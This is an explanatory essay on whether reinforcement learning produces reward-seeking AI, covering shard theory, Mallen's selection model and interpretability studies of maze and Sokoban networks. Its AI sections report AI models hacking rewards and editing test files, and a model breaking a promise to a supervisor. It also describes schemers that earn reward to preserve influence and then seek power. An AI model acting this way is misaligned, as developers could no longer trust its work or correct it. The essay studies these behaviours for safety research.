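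Textbooks prove that some learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that those proofs assume conditions the real world does not meet, such as an agent that tries every option. Under those conditions, an agent would cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. But an agent that never tries the drug never learns to seek it, and one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that real training produces reward-maximising behaviour, though that outcome could still be likely.

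The human evidence is mixed, as Turner admits. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He says he does not know whether pleasure is close to what the brain uses as reward, but if it is, people care about reward to some extent. He expected trained agents to also develop some concern for reward, but less than for things in the world.

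### When the agent already knows about reward

Turner's essay also describes how a reward optimizer could arise. Someone who eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" will have that thought strengthened along with their other thoughts. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent is thinking about reward when the reward arrives.

Suppose the small network has a second input, h, which is how strongly it represents that grabbing will score well, so that P(grab) = σ(w·g + v·h). If the network has no concept of a score, h is 0 and v stays at 0 however many rewards the network receives. If both inputs are 1 during the rewarded grab, w and v each rise to 0.25. The network will then grab with a probability of 0.56 when there is no juice but it represents that grabbing will score well (h = 1).

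In 2022 Turner was thinking mainly of robots, which would learn the concept of reward late in training, after they had come to care about other things. Language models, by contrast, learn to predict text, including text about reinforcement learning, before they receive any reward, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. By December 2025 Turner had withdrawn his argument about timing and considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. He added that models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may do the same once they identify themselves as clever AI systems.

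*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) suggests that the reasoning behind a good answer matters in training, as well as the answer itself. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat on coding tests, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the encouragement to cheat. The trained model cheated more, although every answer it had learned from was honest. The likely explanation is that the reasoning in those answers focused unusually heavily on passing tests. This may not be the whole explanation, because only half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests.

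Turner still maintains that language models have not become reward optimizers. They often engage in reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. But a model can do this to pass the tests, without aiming for the reward itself. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 per cent of trials, though it was much weaker than today's models.

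Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both tries to influence the reward signal and, across varied tasks, chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time. These criteria are strict enough to exclude a model that always did whatever it thought would please its grader but never tampered with anything, though most people would still say that model was seeking reward.

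Others think that reward-seeking is the natural result of training. Turner recalls arguing with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had told a workshop that trained agents would by default maximise reward in new situations too. Another researcher, Olli Järviniemi, agrees with Turner that reward does not become the agent's goal by definition, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on unit tests. He seems right to separate what is true by definition from what is likely. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking needs an explanation, and there is one for language models that did not apply to his robot.

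### What selection favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which Mallen described kludges of motivations, examines how much the selection argument can predict. Its central idea is that a cognitive pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to select it. As before, a pattern's influence is how much removing it would change the AI's actions.

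In Mallen's coding example, the AI's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the answers. The AI's actions cause tests to pass and scores to rise, which causes reward. Reward then causes the patterns behind those actions to be selected, meaning that they have influence after training, when people use the AI. To predict how a motivation to achieve X will fare, one locates X in this chain and asks whether pursuing X would also cause the motivation to be selected.

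Whether training strengthens a motivation can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose the AI wants a high reward number in the log files. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motivation. But if it can edit the logs without changing the reward used in training, editing them will not help the motivation survive.

Three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible in this simple version of the model. The first, which Mallen calls fitness-seeking, aims at reward, at selection itself or at something very close to them. The second, scheming, aims at something that selection makes possible. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to earn high reward now, because doing so preserves its influence, which it can use to make more paperclips later. The third, a kludge, combines many narrow motivations,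 such as passing tests in one kind of task and flattering the reward model in another. None of these has either of the aims above, but together they earn the highest reward.

All three produce the same behaviour in training but would act differently in other situations. When a test is faulty, each writes the wrong code that passes it, and the training rule rewards them equally. More training of the same sort cannot separate them, because none makes a mistake that the rule could correct.

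| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training task has a faulty test | Passes it for the reward | Passes it to keep its influence | Passes it because it wants tests to pass |
| Developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour, and will retrain an AI that accepts | Accepts | Declines, to avoid losing its influence | Depends on which motivations the offer triggers |
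| People use the AI and nobody scores it | May act as though it could still be in training | Tries to gain lasting power | Depends on its motivations, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

The table omits an AI that wants to do what its developers intend, because such an AI does not earn the highest reward. It would write correct code, fail the faulty test and perhaps report it. Developers can reduce this difference in reward by repairing the tests. They can also tell the AI during training that passing faulty tests is acceptable, so that an AI that follows instructions can score well without disobeying them.

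Besides selection, Mallen's model includes everything that makes some motivations more likely than others before selection acts. There are many more possible long-term goals than versions of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. Reasoning from a distant goal to the present task takes time, which favours kludges. A schemer that only pursues reward during training may lose the rest of its motivation through disuse and become a reward-seeker. Varied training may favour broad motivations over narrow ones. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so we cannot yet conclude from them which kind of AI to expect. Mallen also expects actual systems to fall short of the highest reward, partly because training does not strengthen strategies that the AI never tries.

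### Why the starting point matters

The behavioral selection model works best if the order of events in training makes little difference. But an AI that is penalised early for a clumsy trick may stop trying tricks of that sort, including a subtle one that would have earned reward. Mallen accepts that the model would predict poorly if much of training worked this way.

The policy-gradient rule gives a reason to expect training to reinforce rare ways of reasoning slowly, even when they earn more reward. Suppose an AI reasons about its grader with probability p and otherwise works directly on the task, and reasoning about the grader earns d more reward on average. If one adjustable number sets the log-odds of p, the rule raises that number by an average of αp(1 − p)d per attempt, where α is the learning rate. When p is one half, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When p is one in a thousand, it is about 0.001,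 so the log-odds rises about 250 times more slowly for the same reward advantage. Because of such effects, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes as rich-get-richer dynamics, the strategies a model tries first can determine which solution it learns.

*Physics of RL* (2026) adds that an AI gets better at whatever kind of reasoning it uses. In its simulations of a single task, reasoning about reward took over when it started out earning more and the direct approach improved slowly, or when both started out earning the same and reasoning about reward improved much faster. In other cases the direct approach could take over, although either could eventually have earned full reward. The simulations assume that practice at one kind of reasoning does not help with the other, which *Physics of RL* says is probably unrealistic. Mallen nevertheless welcomed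 the distinction between how much reward a motivation earns and how quickly it improves, which was missing from the behavioral selection model.

If the starting point matters this much, a language model that already reasons about graders when reinforcement learning begins is more likely to learn to seek reward. Researchers can measure whether training has this effect.

### A test that changes the model's beliefs

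*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to distinguish models that try to satisfy their grader from models that try to satisfy their users. The two behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed the grader wanted and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

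Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gave higher scores to one way of building a list in Python, while users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Stating what the grader favoured in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have treated the statement as false or as part of a test.

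The documents had to give the grader and another party opposing preferences. In early trials they gave only one party's preference, and models inferred that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. With opposing preferences, the method usually identified whom a model had learned to please. It worked less well with a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

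The researchers then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, later snapshots behaved much like earlier ones. This makes it less likely that the later snapshots were just better at absorbing the documents, since that should have affected every conflict.

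Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap was also much larger for the late snapshot in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

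The 9 per cent figure is more informative. The late snapshot had already broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it left the task unfinished in most runs, although it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Giving up the task for the sake of reward is close to what Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires. The match is incomplete because keeping a promise may have had some appeal of its own, and the model did not try to take control of the reward.

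Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so the cheating models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

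Researchers have also found signs of reward-seeking inside newer models. According to Anthropic reports cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In terms of the small network above, h is above zero in both models, and in Fable 5 it affects behaviour.

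These findings are strong evidence against Turner's expectation in 2022 that reward would have only a minor place in what trained agents care about. They are consistent with his account of how training works, which allows training to strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. The belief test cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else, since both follow the grader. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs.

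A model can also seek reward in some contexts and not in others. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on a rough sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Reward-seeking would then be one of many contextual influences. Across the o3 snapshots, the preference for the grader grew clearly in short Python tasks and in the tasks with a promise, but unevenly in longer programming exercises and in tasks with a moral dilemma. A contextual influence would produce this pattern, though the snapshots may also have recalled the invented documents less often in the tasks where growth was uneven.

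## Do people and animals have habits that set goals?

Psychologists have mostly studied habits and planning as competing ways of controlling behaviour. A few have looked for something closer to Turner and Pope's proposal, in which a habit sets the goal and planning determines how to reach it.

In his talk *The Paradox of Automatic Planning* (2013), the psychologist Fiery Cushman said that whenever he sat down to write a manuscript, he thought of ice cream and was soon on his way out of the door. The wish came automatically, much as a habit would, but he still had to put on his shoes and work out how to get to an ice-cream shop.

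The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn which movements bring reward in which situations. Cushman suggested that they also learn which goals to adopt. On this account, adopting the goal "get ice cream" while stuck on a manuscript had been rewarding before, so the same situation brought the goal back, and planning then supplied the steps to reach it.

### Why a planner might need habits

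A planner has to choose a goal before it can look for a way to reach it, and there are too many possible goals to compare them all. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) illustrate this in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* by imagining someone who goes through the possible goals in alphabetical order. Remembering which goals have been worth pursuing in similar situations takes less computation. In Q-learning notation, an agent that did this would store a value Q(s,g) for each goal g in state s, as well as or instead of a value Q(s,a) for each action a.

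Their example is a journalist who covers a different story every day. Getting interviews was a valuable goal yesterday and will probably be valuable today, so a stored value is good enough to select it. But reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident, so the journalist has to plan the steps afresh for each story.

Parkinson's disease, which impairs the basal ganglia, offers some support for this idea. According to Cushman, patients who cannot start a movement often say that their thoughts feel frozen too. People with ALS, which also takes away movement, think as fast as ever. He nevertheless called the idea a promissory note. He also noted that it doesn't explain how people know which subgoals lead to a doctorate, since nobody earns enough doctorates to learn this by trial and error. He suspected that people pick up much of this knowledge from their culture.

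### A reward in the wrong place

Many experiments on habit and planning in people use a two-step task. In one version, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other ship's planet otherwise. The player then chooses between two aliens, who may have treasure. If the ship goes to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there, a player acting from habit picks the same ship again because it led to treasure, while a player who plans switches ships because the other one is more likely to fly to that planet. People's choices show a mixture of habit and planning.

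Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, changed the task so that a habit of choosing goals would produce a distinct pattern of choices. In the version that Kool and colleagues describe, each trial offers two of four buttons. Buttons 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and buttons 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Every button also has the same small chance of leading to a green state. Suppose the player presses button 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands in green and wins a reward. The next trial offers buttons 3 and 4.

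| How the player chooses | What the reward changes | Effect on the choice between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Habits for actions | The stored value of pressing 1 | None |
| Planning | The estimated value of green | None |
| Habits for goals | The stored value of aiming for blue | Button 3 becomes more likely |

Planning has no effect here because the reward raises the values of buttons 3 and 4 equally. If every button reaches green 20 per cent of the time, and the reward raises the player's estimate of green by 2 points, both values rise by 0.4 points.

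Kool and colleagues report that players in several experiments shifted toward the button that shared a goal with the one they had pressed. Blue was unrelated to the reward, so a player who was only planning would have no reason to aim for it. The reward seems to have strengthened whatever goal the player had at the time, just as reward strengthened the baby's tendency to look for juice.

The result is good evidence that reward can reinforce something more general than a movement. It is weaker evidence that a habit can set a goal for a capable planner, because getting to blue takes a single press. Players might also have learned to think of 1 and 3 as "the blue buttons" and credited the reward to the pair. An experimenter could check this by introducing a fifth button after the reward and only then telling players that it leads to blue. If players preferred the new button, the old grouping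 could not explain why.

There is less evidence from other animals, and Balleine's lever-and-chain experiment is evidence against habits setting goals. If the habit of pressing the lever had given the well-fed rats the goal of getting food, they should have gone on to pull the chain. In this case, the habit led the rats to press the lever without making them want the food that the chain delivered.

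### How hard is it to drop a rewarded goal?

If goals can become habitual, they should be hard to abandon when circumstances change. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues tested this with 86 people in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (2024). Each trial showed a cloud of moving shapes, and a symbol in the middle indicated whether to judge their colour, form or direction of movement. Correct answers earned a reward 85 per cent of the time under one of these rules and 15 per cent of the time under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants did 192 more trials, knowing that none would earn a reward.

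The formerly rewarded rule kept its advantage. The odds of a correct answer were 15 per cent higher under that rule than under the others, and answers were 1.7 per cent faster. Every display contained all three features, and all three rules used the same two keys, so the reward cannot simply have strengthened a link between a particular display and a key.

But the participants remained flexible. In the unrewarded phase, they followed the other rules equally well whether or not the formerly rewarded rule was also in use. While rewards were available, competition from the rewarded rule slowed them by about 1.5 per cent but did not reliably reduce their accuracy. Even then, switching away from the rewarded rule took no longer than switching between the other two.

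A symbol showed which rule to use on every trial, so the experiment measured how readily people took up a goal that someone else had chosen. Any bias could be larger when people choose their own goals. It is also unclear whether one session is enough to create a strong habit.

*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* found more inflexibility. Researchers told participants to seek a feature worth a point on some trials, and to avoid a different feature that lost them a point on others. The second feature carried no penalty on the reward-seeking trials, yet participants tended to keep avoiding it. This resembles a goal that stays active after it stops being useful. The result may reflect how people respond to punishment more than how they handle goals in general, because a person who wrongly ignores a danger often loses more than one who wrongly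 avoids something harmless.

Addiction may involve both kinds of habit. Ballard and colleagues point out that someone addicted to a drug may move toward it automatically on seeing a cue, but may also explore new ways of getting it. This exploration is hard to explain as a fixed response, because the person may never have used those methods before.

### Plans that call on habits

Goals can also trigger habits, which is at least as familiar as habits setting goals. For example, someone decides to eat at the restaurant across the road, and the decision triggers a well-practised routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* traces this idea to William James, who thought that people deliberate only occasionally, mainly to choose and start habitual sequences of actions.

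In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) argued that this arrangement could explain results that others had attributed to stored values. On their account, practice joins several actions into a single unit. A goal-directed process chooses the unit, which then runs to the end without responding to what happens along the way. A person may therefore keep performing an action that has become pointless because it is in the middle of a sequence they chose as a whole.

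Fifteen people did 270 trials of a two-step task. They pressed one of two keys, which brought up one of two slot machines, and then pressed one of the same two keys to play it. The left key usually brought up the first machine, but 30 per cent of the time it brought up the second. Suppose a player presses left, gets the first machine, presses right and wins. On the next trial the player presses left again but gets the second machine. A player who has stored separate values for each situation has no reason to press right because of the earlier win, but one who has stored "left, then right" as a unit will press right anyway.

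The players tended to repeat the second press on the different machine, but only if they had just won and had repeated the first press. They were also faster when they repeated it. One would expect this if they had already chosen the second press when they made the first. Dezfouli and Balleine then fitted two families of models to all the choices, and the family with stored sequences was the better one with a probability of about 0.99.

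The experiment had only fifteen participants, too few to show how common such sequences are. It also left open whether people evaluate a whole sequence by predicting its outcome or by using a stored value, as a model-free learner would. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) designed two experiments to distinguish stored values from stored sequences and found evidence that people use both.

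Stored sequences do not explain why players chose a different button that led to blue, because a player who had stored a sequence starting with button 1 would have no reason to press button 3. Habitual goals and habitual sequences can also occur in the same behaviour. Someone going to the ice-cream shop may choose that goal out of habit, plan the route, and tie their shoes and open the door out of habit. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether, in general, habits control goals or goals control habits.

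### Planning only part of the way

Planning can also give way to stored values partway through a single decision. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". The agent simulates the first k steps of each option and adds up the rewards it expects. It then adds the stored value of the best action available where the simulation stops:

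Qₖ(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q_habit(sₖ,a′)

Here r₀ is the reward expected from the first step, r₁ from the second, and so on. The situation after k steps is sₖ. If the result of an action is uncertain, the agent averages over the possible results. When k is 0, the agent uses only the stored value and so acts from habit. The agent doesn't use stored values when k is large enough to reach the end of the task.

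The maze with cheese and raisins illustrates the in-between case. The agent knows that the cheese has just spoiled but has not yet updated its stored value of 10 for eating it. An agent that plans one step predicts that the left door leads to the cheese room and then looks up the old value. An agent that plans two steps also simulates eating the cheese.

| Steps planned | Left door on the first run | Right door on the first run | Wasted trips to the cheese |
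|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 (stored) | 5.4 (stored) | 3 |
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0 |

The one-step planner goes left once and tastes the cheese, which lowers the stored value from 10 to 5. On the second run, the left door is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent goes right.

Suppose that before the first run, someone locks the left door and opens a passage from the start to the cheese room. If the one-step planner knows about the passage, it will take it at once, although it has never gone that way and the cheese is worthless. It gets around an obstacle as a goal-directed agent would, but ignores devaluation as a habitual one would. A habit of choosing goals could produce the same combination if the agent started planning without checking whether the goal was still worth reaching. Someone who saw only the skilful route-finding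 might wrongly conclude that the agent valued the outcome.

Keramati and colleagues tested whether people plan in this way by extending the two-step task to three stages, with a reward that moved among four final states. Suppose a player's first choice leads to the usual second stage, but the next choice leads to an unusual final state, where the reward happens to be. A player who plans through all the stages will switch to the other first choice, because it leads to that final state more reliably. A player who plans only one step ahead will repeat the first choice, because it leads to the second stage that came before the reward.

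One group of fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another group of fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning, but the group with less time relied more on one-step planning. At the second stage, where only one step remained, the estimated weight of habit was 0.59 in the 0.7-second group and 0.37 in the two-second group. The models that best fitted the first choice did not include pure habit.

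This last result also counts against habits of goal selection, at least in this task. If reward had strengthened the goal a player was aiming for, the player would have repeated the first choice after every win, however the win came about, but players did not do this. They may not have relied on stored goals because the reward stayed in one place for only about five trials on average, so those goals would soon have been out of date. Cushman and Morris found a real effect, but people evidently do not select goals by habit in every problem.

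Planning takes mental effort as well as time. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to remember two numbers during some trials of the spaceship task. On those trials, their choices showed almost no sign of planning. Magnetic stimulation that disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain area important for mental control, also made people rely more on habit. People planned more when larger rewards were at stake, but only if planning improved their results. A trigger that usually leads to an elaborate plan may therefore lead only to a routine response when the person is busy.

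Kool and colleagues suggest that stored values might also determine which options a person considers at all, so that planning examines only those few. They present this as a question for future work. The idea matches the first part of Pope's account of values, that they bias which plans come to mind, though he and Turner developed their ideas separately from this research.

### Habits that planning has trained

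Planning can change habits even when a person is not choosing anything. In Dyna, a design Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, an agent uses its world model to simulate experiences and updates its stored values as though they had happened. The agent can then choose quickly and still benefit from earlier planning.

Gershman and two other researchers tested this idea in people, as Kool and colleagues describe. Participants learned that option A led to one room and option B to another, and then that A gave a larger reward than B. Next, they started inside the rooms and learned that B's room gave a larger reward than A's. Finally, they chose between A and B again, knowing that only this choice would earn a reward.

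Participants shifted toward B. Learning only from direct experience should not have caused this shift, because they had never gone from B to the better room since the payments changed. Planning at the moment of choice should not have caused it either, because the rooms no longer counted. Keeping participants' memory busy while they learned about the rooms reduced the shift, and a short rest before the final choice increased it. Keeping their memory busy during the final choice made no difference. This suggests that participants had already connected the room payments with A and B, and that the choice itself required little planning.

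Rats may do something similar. While a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that respond to particular places replay sequences of activity. The rat could learn from these replays as imagined journeys, but the replays alone do not establish that it does.

This possibility complicates the outcome devaluation test. Suppose the model-free agent in the maze also had a world model and spent the night simulating trips to the spoiled cheese. In the morning it would turn right on its first run by looking up its stored values. A rat that stops pressing its lever as soon as its food loses value may likewise have revised a habit before the test. To distinguish a revised habit from planning, an experimenter has to control what the animal does between devaluation and the test, or interfere with planning during the test.

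### Whether these are habits at all

Some psychologists would not use the word "habit" for a learned tendency to adopt a goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, even though he knows it is closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door. They hold, as most modern accounts do, that familiar surroundings trigger habitual responses directly. In their view, the sight of the campus triggered the professor's usual route, and his goal of getting into the building guided him only once that route was blocked.

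The example comes from Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska, who argued in 2020 that habits serve goals. On their view, one could say that the professor wanted to reach his office but forgot about the closure. Both accounts predict the wrong turn and the correction. Seeing the professor walk to the old door on a day when he had no reason to enter the building would distinguish them.

Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends partly on how one defines a habit. If a habit must link a situation to a particular response, then whatever led players to press a new button for blue was not a habit. It could still be a contextual influence, which does not have to be tied to one response.

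A more substantial disagreement concerns the role of reward. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig model habits without values. Taking an action in a situation strengthens the habit of taking it there, whether or not a reward follows. Rewards matter only because they lead the goal-directed system to repeat rewarded actions. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* presents a model that relies on repetition in a similar way. It was developed for a task in which 60 people had to act quickly, sometimes in line with a practised sequence and sometimes against it.

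Repetition alone does not easily explain the results of the experiment with coloured states. A player who presses button 1 and lands in green has aimed for blue once, whether or not green brings a reward. If the habit of aiming for blue grew only through repetition, it would strengthen equally in both cases. But the players' later choices depended on whether they had received a reward. People may well have habits that depend on repetition, but reward also appears to influence which goals they select.

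*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes another way for habits and goals to combine. In these models, support for each option grows until one reaches a threshold. Habit gives an option a head start, and goals determine how fast its support grows. Suppose the professor's old door starts with 7 points and gains 1 per moment, while the open door starts with none and gains 3. If he decides at 10 points, the old door wins after three moments. If he waits for 20, the open door wins after seven, when the old one has 14. The evidence for giving habits the head start is mostly indirect and comes from experiments in which people judged the direction of moving dots. In those experiments, past choices affected the starting point, and the clarity of the display affected how fast support grew.

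All of these experiments concern brains, which have inborn structures for learning from reward. A policy network begins without any separation between stored values and planning, so training would have to create both and connect them. The reason for storing the value of goals also applies to networks, because no planner can compare every possible goal. But a network might handle that problem differently from any brain. Only examining the insides of trained networks can establish whether any of them use a trigger to select a goal and planning to reach it.

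## Have such influences been found inside trained networks?

To find an influence of the kind Turner and Pope describe, researchers would have to show that something in a network pushes choices only in certain contexts and that the same thing does so by planning. The early evidence on context comes from a network that solves mazes, while the evidence on planning comes mostly from a box-pushing game and from language models that write poetry.

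### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. Turner proposed and supervised the study. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and either moves one square or stays put. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes but headed for the top-right corner in others.

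To test whether the network was choosing between the cheese and the corner at random, the researchers tried to predict where it would go in about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two eventually fork. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which has the same form as the earlier formula for bids when there are two options. Three distances helped: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The longer each distance was, the less likely the network was to go to the cheese. Predictions based on all three were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

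The straight-line distance from the fork is the most interesting of these. Each maze has exactly one route between any two squares, so a network that weighed the cheese against the length of the walk would need the number of steps, not the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues concluded that cheese that looks close activates the pursuit of cheese, which would make apparent closeness a trigger. But the evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Across thirteen networks trained with cheese areas of different sizes, this distance had no measurable effect in three and a slight effect in the opposite direction in one. The other two distances discouraged cheese-seeking in all thirteen.

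The researchers also examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that forms a rough map of the maze. In eleven channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

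When the researchers raised a single value out of 32,768, in one of the eleven channels, the network often walked toward the corresponding square and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more effectively than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

One complaint about shard theory was that nobody could say which parts of a network were separate influences. The maze study partly answers this. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. The agent mostly stopped going to the cheese but still headed for the corner. A similar edit made the corner more attractive, and the two edits worked together without interfering, roughly as one would expect if the influences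 were separate. But subtracting the difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may have removed the trigger and left the influence intact.

The study does not show that the network plans. The network finds its way through unfamiliar mazes, but the researchers did not test whether it predicts where its moves will lead, and it never has to compare two routes to the same place. Two competing spatial rules might be enough to explain this behaviour, one drawing the network toward nearby cheese and the other drawing it up and to the right, along with some way of recognising dead ends. The maze network is good evidence for simple contextual influences, but it remains unclear whether any of them are more than elaborate reflexes.

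### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box on a small walled board onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable, which makes the game a popular test of planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban through model-free training. The network keeps its memory in a grid that matches the board and updates it three times before each move. Bush and colleagues required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

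The researchers looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one kind of information from a network's activity. For every square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

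When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra updates, the routes they read from its memory also became better predictions of what it later did. In some levels, the first route led to a dead end and the network replaced it with a longer one that worked. This is the evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and it consists largely of examples.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. With edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of the levels with two walking routes, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent of those with two pushing routes. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent,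 respectively. The result for boxes is more convincing because the success of random edits varied widely in the walking levels.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its plans. Some channels store future moves. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network's weights then extend the path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

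When the researchers erased what the 59 path-storing channels carried over from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not explain the difference.

These studies show that model-free training can produce a planner, and that the network learns part of a world model, since its weights represent where each move leads. They also give a concrete meaning to the idea of competition inside a network, which critics of shard theory had found obscure. But the competitors are routes to the same goal. The network has only one task, so the experiments could not show an influence that plans in one context and is inactive in another.

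Taufeeque and colleagues call their network an agentic mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The label seems fair within Sokoban, although the network's preferences are cruder than it suggests. The network favours short routes only because they tend to connect first. The researchers used this tendency to make it choose the longer of two paths.

The network's design also suits the game unusually well, because it has a memory shaped like the board and makes several updates per move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network of a more common design, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

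An agent with an explicit world model does not necessarily plan accurately with it either. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three designs on simple physical tasks, such as controlling a pole hinged to a moving cart. Agents of two designs could earn high reward even though their models predicted poorly only a few steps ahead. They may have learned shortcuts for the task, or the part that chooses actions may have made up for the model's mistakes. An agent's success and design are poor guides to whether it plans, and interventions like those in Sokoban are much better evidence.

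### Rhymes prepared in advance

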